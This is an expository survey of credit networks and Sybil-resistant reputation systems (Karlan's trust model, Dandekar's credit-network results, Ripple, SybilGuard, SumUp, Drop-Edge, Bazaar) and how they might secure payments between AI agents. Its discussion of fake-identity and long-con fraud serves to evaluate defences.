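In the model of Karlan and colleagues, people keep their promises in order to keep their relationships. Karlan and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the sociologist James Coleman. A Norwegian shipowner needed a ship back from a repair yard in Amsterdam, which demanded 200,000 pounds in cash before the weekend. The owner phoned a banker at Hambros in London, who telexed a bank in Amsterdam and asked it to pay the yard. The Amsterdam bank had no connection with the shipowner, but it could rely on its relationship with Hambros, which could rely on its relationship with the owner.

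In the formal model, each link's value is what the relationship is worth to the two people it connects. A borrower who keeps the lender's car breaks a promise to the friend who vouched for them and loses that friendship. The friend will compensate the lender as long as the lender's friendship is worth more to them than the compensation. Karlan and colleagues proved that the highest value anyone can safely borrow equals the maximum flow between borrower and lender, where each link's capacity is its value.

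The theory was tested in two shantytowns in Peru, where 46% of households had recently borrowed from people they knew. A link counted as strong if it was in the top third for time spent together. When the flow between two people increased by one strong link, the probability of a loan rose by a factor of 2.7. Indirect chains mattered about as much as direct ties, and the weakest link in a chain determined its effect. These are correlations, and close friends may lend for many reasons, but generosity alone wouldn't explain why the weakest link matters when it is between two other people.

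*Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2011) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with cosigned loans. Releasing the cosigner from responsibility reduced repayment if the cosigner was a direct friend of the borrower, but otherwise had no effect. Karlan and colleagues suggest that people who cosign for non-friends choose borrowers they know to be reliable, while friends also accept riskier borrowers because they count on the friendship to get the loan repaid or want to help.

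An AI agent has no friendship to lose, so the relationship would have to be between principals, such as two firms that expect to do business with each other for years. Otherwise, the neighbours would need another reason to honour their IOUs, such as a contract or a deposit.

### Whether the credit runs out

Each purchase uses up credit in one direction and creates it in the other, so payments could start to fail because all the remaining credit runs in the wrong direction. In the 2010 paper, Dandekar and colleagues studied how often this happens when participants trade at random. Every link in their model has the same total capacity c, counting both directions together, and every payment is one unit. At each step a random participant tries to pay another, and A is as likely to pay B as B is to pay A. The payment goes through if a chain of links with enough credit connects them. Otherwise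 it fails and no credit changes.

They proved that the choice of chain has no effect on which later payments succeed. The reason lies in the total credit that each participant currently offers its neighbours. A payment lowers this total for the payee, raises it for the payer, and leaves it unchanged for a middleman, which offers less on one side and more on the other. In the example, v offered w 6 dollars before the purchase, and afterwards offered w 2 and u 4. The totals after a payment are therefore the same whichever chain it took.

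For any cut, the totals of everyone on one side add up to the credit between members of that side plus the capacity of the cut. The total credit between members never changes, since whatever one direction of a link loses the other gains. So the totals determine the capacity of every cut, and with it the maximum flow between any two participants. As a result, no one has to plan routes with future payments in mind, unless middlemen charge fees, as Dandekar and colleagues note.

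They also proved that with balanced demand, every reachable set of totals is equally likely in the long run. *Credit Networks* (Goel, 2022) gives the simplest case. Two participants who share a link of capacity c can divide it in c + 1 ways, and the payer has nothing left in only one of them, so a payment succeeds with probability c/(c + 1). If the only route crosses L links, the payment succeeds with probability (c/(c + 1))ᴸ. With a capacity of ten payments per link, that is 91% for one link and 39% for ten.

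The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the network. The table gives long-run failure rates for n participants, ignoring constant factors, followed by the values for 100 participants with links that carry ten payments each. The last column is for a central currency with the same total credit.

| Shape of the network | Long-run failure rate | With n = 100 and c = 10 | Central currency |
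|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 1/(nc) | about 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Star, with everyone linked to one centre | 1/c | 17% | 9% |
| Ring | approaches 100% as n grows | 80% | 9% |
| Line | approaches 100% as n grows | 82% | 9% |

On a long ring or line, only near neighbours can reliably pay each other. Dandekar and colleagues' summary table lists the success rate on a line as c/n², but their formula gives about 2c/n, roughly the same as for a ring. Either way, nearly all payments fail once the line is long enough.

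Real networks are neither lines nor complete, so the simulations used two kinds of random network. In the first, links form between random pairs, and in the second, newcomers prefer to link to participants who already have many links. With 200 participants, an average of 25 neighbours each and links that could carry a single payment, more than 90% of payments succeeded in both kinds. With 10 neighbours, the success rate was between 75% and 78%, and it hardly changed as the network grew from 20 participants to 500. The failure rate in the first kind was close to 2 divided by the product of c and the average number of neighbours. This pattern is a conjecture based on the simulations, whereas the results in the table are proven.

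Dandekar and colleagues compared the credit network with a central currency issued by a bank that everyone trusts without limit. The bank gives n people a total of C units to spend, and a payment fails only when the payer has none, which happens with probability (n − 1)/(C + n − 1). With the same total credit as the simulated network of 200, about 7% of payments would fail, compared with somewhat under 10% in the credit network. A well-connected credit network therefore has only slightly more failed payments, and it doesn't need a bank that everyone trusts.

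Participants have to risk a fair amount of money. If each payment in the simulated network is for a 100-dollar cleaning job, the average participant offers its neighbours 1,250 dollars of credit so that nine in ten jobs can go ahead. Doubling the credit lines would roughly halve the number of failed payments, but it would also double the amount a trusted cheat can steal.

### When some participants only buy

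All these results assume that money flows equally in both directions. AI agents are unlikely to trade like that. A firm's purchasing agent almost always buys, and a cleaning agent mostly sells. In the first example, w couldn't make a second 4-dollar purchase from u, because v's line to w had only 2 dollars left.

A participant can never spend more than its earnings plus its credit line. On a single link that can carry ten payments, 9% of payments fail when demand is balanced. If one side makes 60% of the payments, about 20% fail in the long run, and if it makes 90%, 80% fail. A larger link delays the problem but hardly changes the 20% and 80% failure rates. Dandekar and colleagues left other patterns of demand as an open question.

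A network of buyers and sellers therefore has to settle its debts in ordinary money from time to time. If w pays v 4 dollars and v passes it on to u, the credit lines return to 10 and 6, and w can buy again. The credit network then lets buyers run up small debts between settlements. A system like x402 could carry the settlement payments. They would be irreversible, but that would do no harm here because the buyer already has the work.

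The longer an agent goes between settlements, the more credit it needs. An agent that spends 60 dollars a day, evenly, needs a line of 60 dollars if it settles once a day and 6 dollars if it settles ten times. More frequent settlement reduces the amount that w can steal, but it adds fees and requires w and v to keep more cash ready.

### Whether anyone would offer enough credit

So far we have assumed that the credit lines already exist. In practice somebody has to offer them, and an intermediary like v takes a risk so that two other people can trade. Dandekar and colleagues modeled this as a game in the 2015 paper. Each participant first decides whom to trust and for how much, then gains from purchases and loses from defaults.

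If participants trust and trade only with a fixed circle of friends, then under fairly mild conditions on the size of purchases, any arrangement that nobody wants to leave is also the best one for the group. This no longer holds once payments can pass through middlemen. Suppose four participants, a, b, d and e, are in a row, and each has one unit of credit to offer to someone next to it. The most valuable trade is between a and e, at the two ends, and it requires b or d to offer its unit to the other. But b trades only with a, and d only with e. If b moved its credit from a to d, it would have more trouble buying from a and would gain nothing from the trade between a and e. So b keeps its credit where it is, and d does the same for the same reason. The outcome can be worse than the best one by any factor, depending on how much a and e wanted to trade.

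*Strategic Payment Routing in Financial Credit Networks* (Cheng, Liu and Wellman, 2016) adds interest to the credit lines to pay the middlemen. This gives participants a reason to offer credit lines, but it also blocks some payments, because a middleman will pass one on only if the interest it receives covers the interest it pays.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations with 61 participants and up to 32 simple strategies, such as trusting the safest few or the most frequent trading partners. The 12 settings they tried varied in three ways. The average chance that a participant would default was 10%, 33% or 50%; buyers gained an average of 10 or 50 cents on each dollar they spent; and participants either all knew one another's chance of default or had good information only about those near them.

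In 8 of the 12 settings, one stable outcome was that nobody offered any credit. The exceptions were the four settings where buyers gained 50 cents and the average default rate was 10% or 33%. In two settings, with local information, low gains and default rates of 33% or 50%, it was the only stable outcome found. When purchases were valuable and defaults not too common, self-interested participants captured most of the possible gains. The results depend on which strategies were included, though adding 15 more to the original 17 didn't change the general pattern.

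When everyone knew the default rates, participants could all trust the same few safe members, which produced a star-shaped network. These stars disappeared when participants had only local information. A young market of AI agents probably resembles the local case, since most agents have little or no record, and the fake reviews on ERC-8004 show how hard it is to make reliable information public.

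Another weakness of a star is that everything depends on its centre. In the lecture *Strategic formation of Credit Networks*, Goel (2022) says that connecting everyone to a central hub is efficient but bad for robustness and anonymity.

### Ripple, Trustlines and Circles

Ripple put a credit network on a public blockchain and let anyone open a wallet. *Mind Your Credit* (Moreno-Sanchez, Modi and colleagues, 2017) covers its records from January 2013 to August 2017, when the network had 181,233 connected wallets and 352,420 credit links. Most users gave credit lines to *gateways* rather than exchanging IOUs with friends. Gateways are businesses that take a customer's dollars or other currency and issue IOUs for it, much as a bank does. Wallets averaged fewer than four links each. Of the 8.5 million payments that used credit links, 68% passed through at most one intermediary.

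This worked well for moving money. In 92.6% of 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of wallets, the maximum flow was limited only by the credit on the sender's or receiver's own links, not by the middle of the network. Those links could still hold very little credit, so 92.6% is not the share of payments that would have succeeded.

Ordinary Ripple users proved reluctant to carry other people's payments. Suppose Charles holds 50 dollars of IOUs from the gateway Gatehub and 100 dollars from another gateway, Bitstamp. A stranger's payment through Charles's wallet can turn some of the Gatehub IOUs into Bitstamp ones without asking Charles. The total stays the same, but Charles may trust Bitstamp less. Ripple's developers added a setting to block such shifts in December 2013 and made blocking the default in March 2015, so new users' wallets then carried other people's payments only if the users chose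 to allow it. In August 2017, more than 11,000 wallets outside the known gateways still allowed the shifts, with at least 13 million dollars exposed to them.

Reliance on gateways made much of the network fragile. The failure of as few as ten could have cut off about 112,000 wallets, which held more than $42 million of credit. Users also gave up much of the protection that credit lines offer, because the default limit on a link was infinite and anyone who never changed it hadn't limited how much they risked on the gateway.

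One gateway, PayRoutes, stopped responding. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues found 621 wallets holding about $4.9 million in PayRoutes IOUs that their owners could neither redeem nor spend in full elsewhere. As the theory predicts, the loss fell on those who had accepted the gateway's IOUs. They could have chosen another gateway, and users had already reported PayRoutes as faulty, but they had no influence over how it ran its business.

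The 4.9 million dollars is a face value, and some holders had paid far less. In October 2016, 51 of these wallets obtained about 12,000 dollars of PayRoutes credit in exchange for Chinese yuan and 12,000 XRP, Ripple's own currency, which together were worth less than 200 dollars elsewhere. Another gateway, DividendRippler, announced its closure and told customers to withdraw their money. It left only about 1,000 dollars behind, spread over 665 wallets.

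Exchange rates caused further losses, which the theory leaves out because it assumes that every participant's IOUs are worth the same. Some Ripple users post standing offers to swap one currency for another. When prices moved sharply between mid-July and mid-August 2017, 84 wallets made more than $4.5 million from offers that users hadn't updated. Software agents that search continuously could find such offers sooner.

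Trustlines, a later project on Ethereum, returned to the original idea of credit lines between people who know each other. Circles, which launched in 2020, uses personal currencies instead of debts. Each member's account creates units at a steady rate as a kind of basic income, and trusting another member means accepting that member's units as equal to one's own. A fake account also creates units, and if someone trusts it, the attacker can swap them for that person's good units. The loss again falls on whoever misplaced the trust, but its size depends on how much good currency the victim holds, not on a sum the victim chose in advance.

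## What can be proved about resisting fake identities

The loss limit in a credit network holds however many names an attacker uses, and nobody has to identify the false ones. This matters because a market without a central authority has almost no way to identify them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without such an authority to certify identities, an attacker can always create false ones, except under assumptions that no real network meets.

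One of those assumptions is that everyone has roughly equal resources. A market could give each identity a puzzle that keeps a whole computer busy, so that one machine couldn't solve puzzles for two identities at once. But an operator who rents a thousand machines for an hour can pass the test for a thousand identities. The market would also have to test every identity at the same moment, or one machine could take the tests in turn. Puzzles that only people can solve would be unsuitable for AI agents, and an attacker could still get them solved by posting them on its own website for visitors, as Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) point out in *SybilGuard*.

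A market cannot safely accept a newcomer just because several established members vouch for it, though Douceur notes that this is tempting. Those members may themselves be Sybil identities of the newcomer's owner. Vouching can help only if the market knows more about where the trust comes from.

Most later work assumes that it does, because some of the links between members represent real relationships that an attacker can't create alone. Some researchers use these links to try to detect false identities and exclude them, while others use them to make false identities useless without removing them.

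### Detecting false identities

SybilGuard tries to detect fake identities in a network whose links are friendships between people who trust each other not to run them. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but an honest member must consent to any link with them. Yu and colleagues call a link between a fake identity and an honest member an *attack edge*. If the attacker has many identities but few attack edges, a narrow cut separates the fake part of the network from the honest part.

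SybilGuard uses random walks to exploit this cut. A random walk starts at one member and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current member. In a closely knit network, the walk could soon be almost anywhere. Two honest members' walks will probably cross if each takes somewhat more than √n steps, where n is the number of honest members. They cross for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday (the birthday paradox). If there are few attack edges, walks of this length rarely pass over one.

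To stop an attacker from sending thousands of different walks over one attack edge, each member also makes a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. Two walks that enter by the same link then leave by the same link and stay together from then on. All walks that cross one attack edge therefore follow the same path afterwards and differ only in how many steps they took to reach the edge. An honest member accepts a newcomer if most of its own walks cross one of the newcomer's, and it accepts only one identity for each possible number of steps. With g attack edges and walks of w steps, it will very probably accept at most g × w false identities.

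Yu and colleagues simulated an artificial network of a million members with an average of 24 friends each, where w came to 1,906. With 2,500 attack edges, the guarantee held for 99.8% of honest members, and an honest member accepted another with a probability of 99.8%. But with that many attack edges, the guarantee allows almost 4.8 million false identities (2,500 × 1,906), more than four for every honest member. It ensures an honest majority only if the attacker has fewer than about 525 attack edges. In the simulation, about 100 attackers had 2,500 between them, so about 21 such attackers would reach that limit.

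Later methods allow far fewer false identities per attack edge. *Combating Sybil attacks in cooperative systems* (Tran, 2012) tested one of them, Gatekeeper, against SybilLimit, SybilGuard's successor, with 60 attack edges. SybilLimit admitted 40 to 49 false identities per edge and Gatekeeper admitted 1.5 to 7.1, depending on the network.

All these methods need attack edges to be rare and the honest part of the network to be closely knit throughout. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues doubt that real social networks meet either condition. People accept friend requests from fake accounts much more often than the early work assumed. Honest people also form tight communities with few links between them, so to a member of one community, another can look just like an attacker's cluster. Agents serving Brazilian law firms and agents serving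 Korean game studios might well look fake to each other.

SybilGuard dealt with loosely connected members by first removing anyone with fewer than five links. This step removed more than 85% of the members from one network that Alvisi and colleagues examined, a record of conversations between Wikipedia users. In a market, it would shut out most honest newcomers.

On the Chinese social network RenRen, researchers found fake accounts that each had many honest friends and hardly any links to other fakes, so they didn't form a separate cluster. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack on a Facebook network and measured how often each of five methods, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit and Gatekeeper, ranked a random honest member above a random fake one. Guessing would give 50%, but the methods scored between 34% and 49%.

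Simple checks did better on RenRen. Fake accounts sent requests to strangers, who often refused, and the fake accounts' friends rarely knew each other. A rule based on these two signs caught over 98% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real ones. An attacker who knows the rule can get around it. If honest users accept 10% of a fake account's requests and the threshold for the acceptance rate is 50%, the attacker can reach it by adding eight links to other fakes for each honest friend. But those extra links form clusters that random walks can detect, so Alvisi and colleagues recommend using several methods together.

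They also recommend that a member try only to list trustworthy members of its own community, rather than classify everyone. They prove that short random walks that keep returning to the member can produce this list almost perfectly for most starting points, provided the community is closely knit and has few links to the outside. A firm could use such a list to choose among suppliers near it in the network, but the list wouldn't help it judge an unknown cleaning agent in a distant part of the network.

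### Scores that false identities can't raise

The designers of a market that can't detect false identities can still try to make them useless. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman gave two exact definitions of this goal for reputation scores, which *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses. A score is *value-Sybil-proof* if none of an attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker would with one identity. It is *rank-Sybil-proof* if none of them can outrank a member who would otherwise rank above the attacker.

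Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful score can be Sybil-proof if it depends only on the pattern of links and treats all members alike. In their proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose the attacker ranks last in a market of a hundred members. It creates a hundred identities and links them to each other exactly as the real members are linked. The pattern of links doesn't show which half of the network is the copy, so the score must rate the top member and its copy equally. The attacker now owns an identity that ties for first place.

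A score can avoid this problem if it starts from a particular member or a chosen group, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted list. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says that a Sybil-proof system needs full personalisation, where each member computes its own scores for everyone else. One such score is the maximum flow from the member asking to the member it is asking about. The copied network then scores zero, because no trust flows into it from the firm looking for a cleaner. Identities behind the attacker's real links can't score more than those links carry, so maximum flow is value-Sybil-proof.

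Stannat and colleagues describe it as rank-Sybil-proof as well, but this holds only if members can't withdraw their trust in others. If the firm trusts the attacker for 5 units and a rival for 3, and the attacker trusts the rival for 10, the rival scores 8 and the attacker 5. If the attacker then stops trusting the rival, the rival's score falls to 3 and the attacker ranks higher without using any false identities.

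Maximum flow has a more serious weakness when the firm calculates it separately for each seller. A thousand identities behind the attacker's 5-unit link can each score 5, because calculating one score doesn't use up the link's capacity for the others. The extra identities don't raise any single score, but if the firm risks 5 dollars on each, it can lose 5,000 dollars.

### Making identities share a limit

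The solution is to calculate the flow for everyone at once, so that identities behind the same link have to share its capacity. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) distinguishes this approach from methods that judge each member separately, and proves that those methods can't resist much. If the accepted member with the fewest people vouching for it has four, an attacker who takes over those four accounts can make them vouch for an identity of its own. The method must accept that identity because the pattern of vouching is the same as before, and the attacker can repeat this with any number of other identities.

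Levien used the alternative on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another, and the site calculated a flow from a few founding members, called seeds. Each member had a capacity that depended on their distance from the seeds. One unit was used for the member's own admission, and the rest could pass to people they had certified. A member with a capacity of 3 could therefore bring in at most two others, even if an attacker tricked that member into certifying a thousand false identities.

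The method doesn't judge which two of a member's contacts deserve admission, so false identities can also take the places of honest newcomers. Levien reported very little spam or abuse on the site, which had over 1,000 active members in its certification network, but called this evidence anecdotal. There was no site with a different method to compare it with, and attackers had little money to gain from breaking into a discussion board for programmers.

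Levien also outlined an e-mail system in which messages use up the capacity of the links they cross. Mislove and colleagues developed a similar idea in Ostra, a 2008 system for limiting unwanted messages. A message to a stranger reserves one unit of credit on each link of a chain between sender and recipient. If the recipient wanted the message, the units are released. If not, they move along the chain from sender to recipient, as a payment does in a credit network.

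A spammer with two links that each allow three units can send six unwanted messages before its neighbours stop carrying its mail. Creating more identities behind those two links doesn't raise the limit. Balances slowly return to zero so honest senders can recover from an occasional complaint, but this also lets the spammer keep sending a small number of unwanted messages. Ostra can rely on the recipient's opinion because a message is unwanted if its recipient doesn't want it. Whether a customer list has been cleaned properly doesn't depend on the buyer's opinion, and a buyer may reject good work to avoid paying. Bazaar later adapted Ostra's approach to marketplaces.

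SumUp, which Tran developed with colleagues, applies a shared limit to votes. One trusted member collects them. If it expects 100 votes, it divides 100 tickets among its links. Each neighbour keeps one ticket and divides the rest among links that lead further away, until the tickets run out. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket it received. Links near the collector can carry many votes, but most links further out can carry only one, so an attacker far from the collector can cast only about one vote per attack edge, however many voters it invents. In tests on real social networks, SumUp still counted more than 90% of honest votes.

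An attacker next to the collector can do better, because its links may have received tickets. SumUp therefore reduces the capacity of links that repeatedly carry votes the collector has found to be false. Tran also ran SumUp on voting records from Digg, a website where users voted for news articles, and it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. The researchers checked a random sample of 30 by hand and concluded that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong signs of Sybil attacks.

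SumUp would help against the fake reviews on ERC-8004. If a firm used SumUp to collect reviews, the 20 reviewers who wrote most of the feedback on BSC could influence an agent's rating only as much as their trust links to other members allowed. But ERC-8004 doesn't record who trusts whom, so the firm would first have to get these links from somewhere else.

### When trust has to come from work

Two agents that have never met might try to build trust from nothing by working for each other and telling others about it. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) studied how far this can go. Their main example is file sharing, but the members could also be agents that clean lists for one another. They assume that all work is of the same quality and comes in equal units. A member who has worked for others should find it easier to get work done in return.

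A *work graph* records how much work each member has done for each other member. An arrow from Ann to Bob with the number 10 means that Ann has done 10 units of work for Bob. Each member knows its own dealings at first hand but relies on reports to a central record for everyone else's. The central record publishes these reports but can't check them, and the two sides of a deal may report different amounts.

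When several members ask Ann to do work for them, she chooses the one with the highest score. Bob's score with Ann is the maximum flow of work from Bob to Ann minus the maximum flow from Ann to Bob. The flow can pass through other people, so if Carol did 6 units of work for Bob and Bob did 10 for Ann, Carol scores 6 with Ann even though the two have never dealt with each other.

Members who want work have a reason to lie, so a method called Drop-Edge ignores every report by someone who is currently asking. It applies the following rules to each deal between two members other than Ann:

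- If both members are asking Ann for work, she ignores the deal.
- If one is asking, she uses the other's report.
- If neither is asking, she uses the larger of the two reported amounts.

Ann uses her own records for dealings she took part in. Members then cannot raise their own score or lower a competitor's by lying. Seuken and Parkes call this property *misreport-proofness*.

Drop-Edge doesn't stop Bob from lying on behalf of someone else. Suppose Bob does 10 units of work for Ann, then invents three helpers and reports that each has done 10 units for him. When the helpers ask Ann for work, Drop-Edge accepts Bob's report because he isn't the one asking, and each helper scores 10. If the other applicants score zero, each helper can receive about 10 units before it loses its advantage, so Bob gets about 30 units for the 10 he did, or about 3,000 if he invents three hundred helpers.

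Seuken and Parkes prove three results about how much of this is avoidable. They call an attack *strongly beneficial* if the ratio of the work an attacker receives to the work it does can grow without limit. An attack is *weakly beneficial* if it gets the attacker or one of its identities work they wouldn't otherwise have received, without lowering the attacker's own score.

Their first result concerns *strong transitive trust*, which means that once Bob has done enough work for Ann, she will work for any number of people who have done enough for Bob. Every misreport-proof method with this property allows strongly beneficial attacks. The proof also assumes that members with no dealings don't affect anyone's score, and that the method ignores names. If invented helpers take the place of the real people who worked for Bob, Ann sees the same graph under different names, so she must work for the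 helpers too. Bob doesn't have to do any more work for Ann, however many helpers he invents.

The second result is that losses can be limited if the guarantee is weaker. Under *weak transitive trust*, Bob's standing with Ann has to get work done for only one other person. A variant of Drop-Edge does this by keeping a tally for each member who has worked for Ann. Bob's tally rises by one when he does a unit for her, and falls by one when she works for him or for someone he recommended. His recommendations stop counting once the tally reaches zero, so his invented helpers can receive only about 10 units between them.

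But Ann ignores the tally when she calculates Bob's own score. After his helpers have used up the 10 units, Bob can still ask for 10 himself, so together they get 20 units in return for the 10 he did. The third result is that, under the same two assumptions, any misreport-proof method with even weak transitive trust allows attacks with this kind of gain, called weakly beneficial attacks.

| Method | People one member can recommend | Lying can pay | Bob's return on 10 units of work |
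|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Any number | No | Unlimited |
| Drop-Edge with a tally for recommendations | A limited number | No | About 20 |
| Drop-Edge that also charges Bob for recommendations | A limited number | Yes | About 10 |

The returns in the table are for the example, where other applicants score zero. The last method lowers Bob's own score whenever someone he recommended receives work. His helpers then bring him nothing, but his score also drops when his recommendation is truthful. If Carol really did work for Bob and he reports it, she can use up his standing with Ann. He is therefore better off not reporting it, and then Carol can't get credit for her work.

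Credit networks make the same charge, but members accept it in advance when they offer a credit line. Seuken and Parkes explain that this makes credit networks Sybil-proof in the sense that matters here, because Bob would have to pay for any work his invented helpers received. However, credit networks need people who already trust each other, while Drop-Edge was meant for strangers.

Stannat and colleagues found a mistake in an impossibility proof that Seuken and Parkes published in 2011. The proof counted an attack as unlimited when the attacker did no work and received only a finite amount. The theorem failed under stricter definitions of cost and profit, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The 2014 paper instead compares work received with work done as the number of false identities grows, and it explicitly assumes that one member can recommend any number of others.

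### What receipts and payment records add

The 2014 results assume that dealings are private, that nobody can verify reports, and that members start with no ties. They also assume that two members can't exchange work and payment at the same moment. These assumptions fit agents that pay through x402 somewhat less well, because those agents can sign receipts and their payments appear on a public blockchain.

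A signed receipt prevents one side from inventing a deal with an honest partner, because Bob can't claim that Carol worked for him unless she signs. A market with receipts wouldn't need Drop-Edge's rules about whose report to believe, and Stannat and colleagues mention signed records as an alternative to Drop-Edge. But Bob can still invent deals with fake identities he controls, because he can sign for them. Tran gives an example from file sharing, where someone uses a false identity to issue himself many receipts for uploads that never happened.

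A public payment record removes some privacy, but it doesn't show who owns the addresses. Bob can pay his helper and keep the money, just as an operator on ERC-8004 can pay its own agent before reviewing it. A score that rises with past payments is therefore open to the same attack as one based on reports.

Payments solve the problem if a member must pay for the work it receives instead of citing earlier payments. Bob's helpers can't buy anything from Ann unless he gives them money, and splitting 100 dollars among three names still leaves only 100 dollars to spend. Seuken and Parkes accept that ordinary or electronic currency would be Sybil-proof in this sense if the exchange were simultaneous or a contract bound both sides. An x402 payment for a customer list isn't simultaneous, because the buyer pays before it can tell whether the file is any good. The remaining requirement is a relationship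 that existed before the first deal, which neither receipts nor payment records provide.

### The cost of updating trust safely

Even when such relationships exist, members must adjust their trust after each deal, and an attacker can exploit the adjustments. Resnick and Sami (2009) studied this in a model where every member keeps a trust account for each of the others, much like a credit line, and can trade through an intermediary if the balance is too low.

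Their safety condition, *sum-Sybil-proofness*, concerns the total trust that all of an attacker's identities hold, not the score of any one identity. They proved that any method that satisfies it must sometimes reduce the community's expected total trust, even after deals that are profitable on average.

Under a simple rule for updating trust, total trust can fall even when jobs are profitable on average. Suppose a firm hires a cleaner because a middleman vouches for them. The job has a 60% chance of gaining the firm 10 dollars and a 40% chance of losing it 10, so the firm gains 2 dollars on average. After a success, the firm raises its trust in the middleman by 10 dollars. The middleman can't safely raise its trust in the cleaner, because the firm and the cleaner might be one person using two names to stage the job. After a failure, the firm lowers its trust in the middleman by 10 dollars,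 and the middleman lowers its trust in the cleaner by the same amount. The expected change in total trust is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, a loss of 2 dollars.

A community that keeps making such deals will run short of trust, even though its members are making money. Resnick and Sami conclude that members may have to limit how often they trade through others if they want their trust accounts to grow. They also give a method that achieves the fastest expected growth possible under their condition. For a market of AI agents this limit is a real drawback, because trading with strangers is the main reason for having a trust network. Direct deals don't cause the same loss, but they require two agents who already trust each other.

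### Attackers who earn their trust

All of these protections depend on honest members rarely trusting an attacker. SybilGuard, Advogato and SumUp limit the harm per misplaced link, and the credit-network theorem limits it to the total credit on such links. None of them limits how many links an attacker can get. Yu and colleagues say that SybilGuard relies on how hard it is to make many real friends. In their simulation, 100 attackers each had to win the trust of about 25 people.

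For an operator of AI agents, 2,500 customers is a modest business. If a market treats satisfied customers as trust links, the operator gains attack edges by doing good work that its customers pay for. Five honest jobs for each of 1,000 firms, at 20 dollars' profit per job, would earn 100,000 dollars. If each firm then trusts the agent enough to pay 100 dollars in advance, the operator can take another 100,000 dollars by cheating them all on the same day.

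A person could also do this, but would need far more time to deal with 1,000 customers and would find it harder to cheat them all at once. The simulations don't address the question, because they fix in advance the number of attack edges or the chance that an honest member accepts one. Yu and colleagues did recognise that an attacker can behave well at first and later do more damage than its good behaviour was worth, giving the example of someone who stores another user's backup files and then throws them away.

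A market can adopt the TrustDavis rule, under which members back a trading partner with only part of their profits from that partner. If each of the 1,000 firms gained 10 dollars per job, it could trust the agent for at most 50 dollars after five jobs, so the operator could steal at most 50,000 dollars. But the firms couldn't pay 100 dollars in advance until the tenth job, and a new honest cleaner would have to wait just as long.

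The market could also accept only links between principals who know each other, such as firms with a signed contract. An operator can't create 1,000 such links by running more software. But the network would then leave out many of the small operators and unknown agents that firms wanted it to reach.

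## Limiting payments by available trust: Bazaar and AgentValve

A marketplace can stop an operator from using the same trust links to rob many customers at once, even though it can't stop the operator from earning those links with honest work. Post, Shah and Mislove (2011) designed *Bazaar* to do this for sites like eBay, where one seller had opened 260 accounts, faked praise for them and stolen more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

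eBay's feedback score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. Sales in progress didn't affect it, so a seller could take payment for a large number of items before the first complaint arrived. A cheap sale counted as much as an expensive one, so a seller could hide two large thefts among hundreds of small honest sales. Praise also counted the same whoever gave it, and about 350 eBay auctions were openly selling positive feedback at prices from one cent to 99 cents.

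### How Bazaar works

Bazaar links two traders once a sale between them has succeeded. The link works in both directions, and its capacity is the total value of their successful sales, so sales of 5 and 10 dollars create a 15-dollar link. The marketplace builds this network from its own records, without requiring traders to declare whom they trust.

Before each sale, Bazaar flags it if the maximum flow between buyer and seller is less than the price, and the marketplace can then block the sale or require escrow or insurance. Otherwise, Bazaar holds capacity equal to the price along the chains connecting buyer and seller. In one example, A pays D 10 dollars for a purchase, and Bazaar holds 2 dollars of capacity on the chain through B and 8 dollars on the chain through C.

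Nobody can use that capacity until A reports how the sale went. If A is satisfied, Bazaar releases the capacity and adds a new 10-dollar link directly between A and D. If A's report is neutral, or A doesn't report by a deadline, Bazaar releases the capacity without adding a link. If A complains, Bazaar permanently removes the capacity.

Because of the hold, false identities behind one link have to share its capacity, so a group of cheats can steal at most the total value of the honest sales that link them to honest traders.

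The operator who does five 100-dollar jobs for each of 1,000 firms ends up with links worth 500,000 dollars and can still steal that much, although the jobs brought in only 100,000 dollars of profit. Under the TrustDavis rule, where buyers risk only part of what they have gained from a seller, the limit was 50,000 dollars. Bazaar's limit is higher because it counts the full price of each job, which also lets an honest newcomer build up trust much faster.

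A newcomer starts without links. A friend in the marketplace can lend the newcomer some by putting the friend's own links at risk. Otherwise, the newcomer can deposit money with the marketplace, which creates links of the same total value to randomly chosen members. The newcomer can ask for the money back later, unless fraud has used up the links. A cheat who enters this way loses as much as he steals, but the marketplace keeps the deposit, and the design includes no way to pass it on to the victim.

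Post and colleagues argue that buyers have no reason to complain falsely, because a complaint removes capacity from the buyer's own links too. But this also discourages truthful complaints, since a cheated buyer who stays silent gets the capacity back and acquires no new link to the cheat. Complaining reduces how much the cheat can steal from then on, but that mostly benefits other people.

### Results on eBay data

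Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of public feedback from five categories of eBay's British site, with about 8.9 million ratings and 3.2 million users. They built the network from a random 80% of the ratings and replayed the other 20%. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% (clothes) and 4.7% (electronics) of the sales that buyers had rated positively.

These figures exclude users with fewer than five transactions in the period, because many users had traded only once and Bazaar would have flagged nearly all their transactions. A young market such as ERC-8004's consists largely of users with few transactions.

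The researchers then made a random 1% of users malicious and had others buy from them until Bazaar flagged every further sale. No malicious user stole more than the value of their earlier honest sales, as the theory predicts.

They also estimated how much fraud Bazaar would have prevented. Bazaar wouldn't have let the value of a seller's negatively rated sales exceed the value of their positively rated ones, so they calculated this excess for each seller. The total was about £165,000, or 36% of the value of all negatively rated sales.

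The total is calculated from the ratings without replaying the network, and it could be too high or too low. Some complaints were about lost parcels or misunderstandings, and some sellers may have had many good sales before the 90 days began. But a seller who cheated first and traded honestly afterwards may add nothing to the total, even though Bazaar would have blocked the early thefts.

### Making the calculation fast enough

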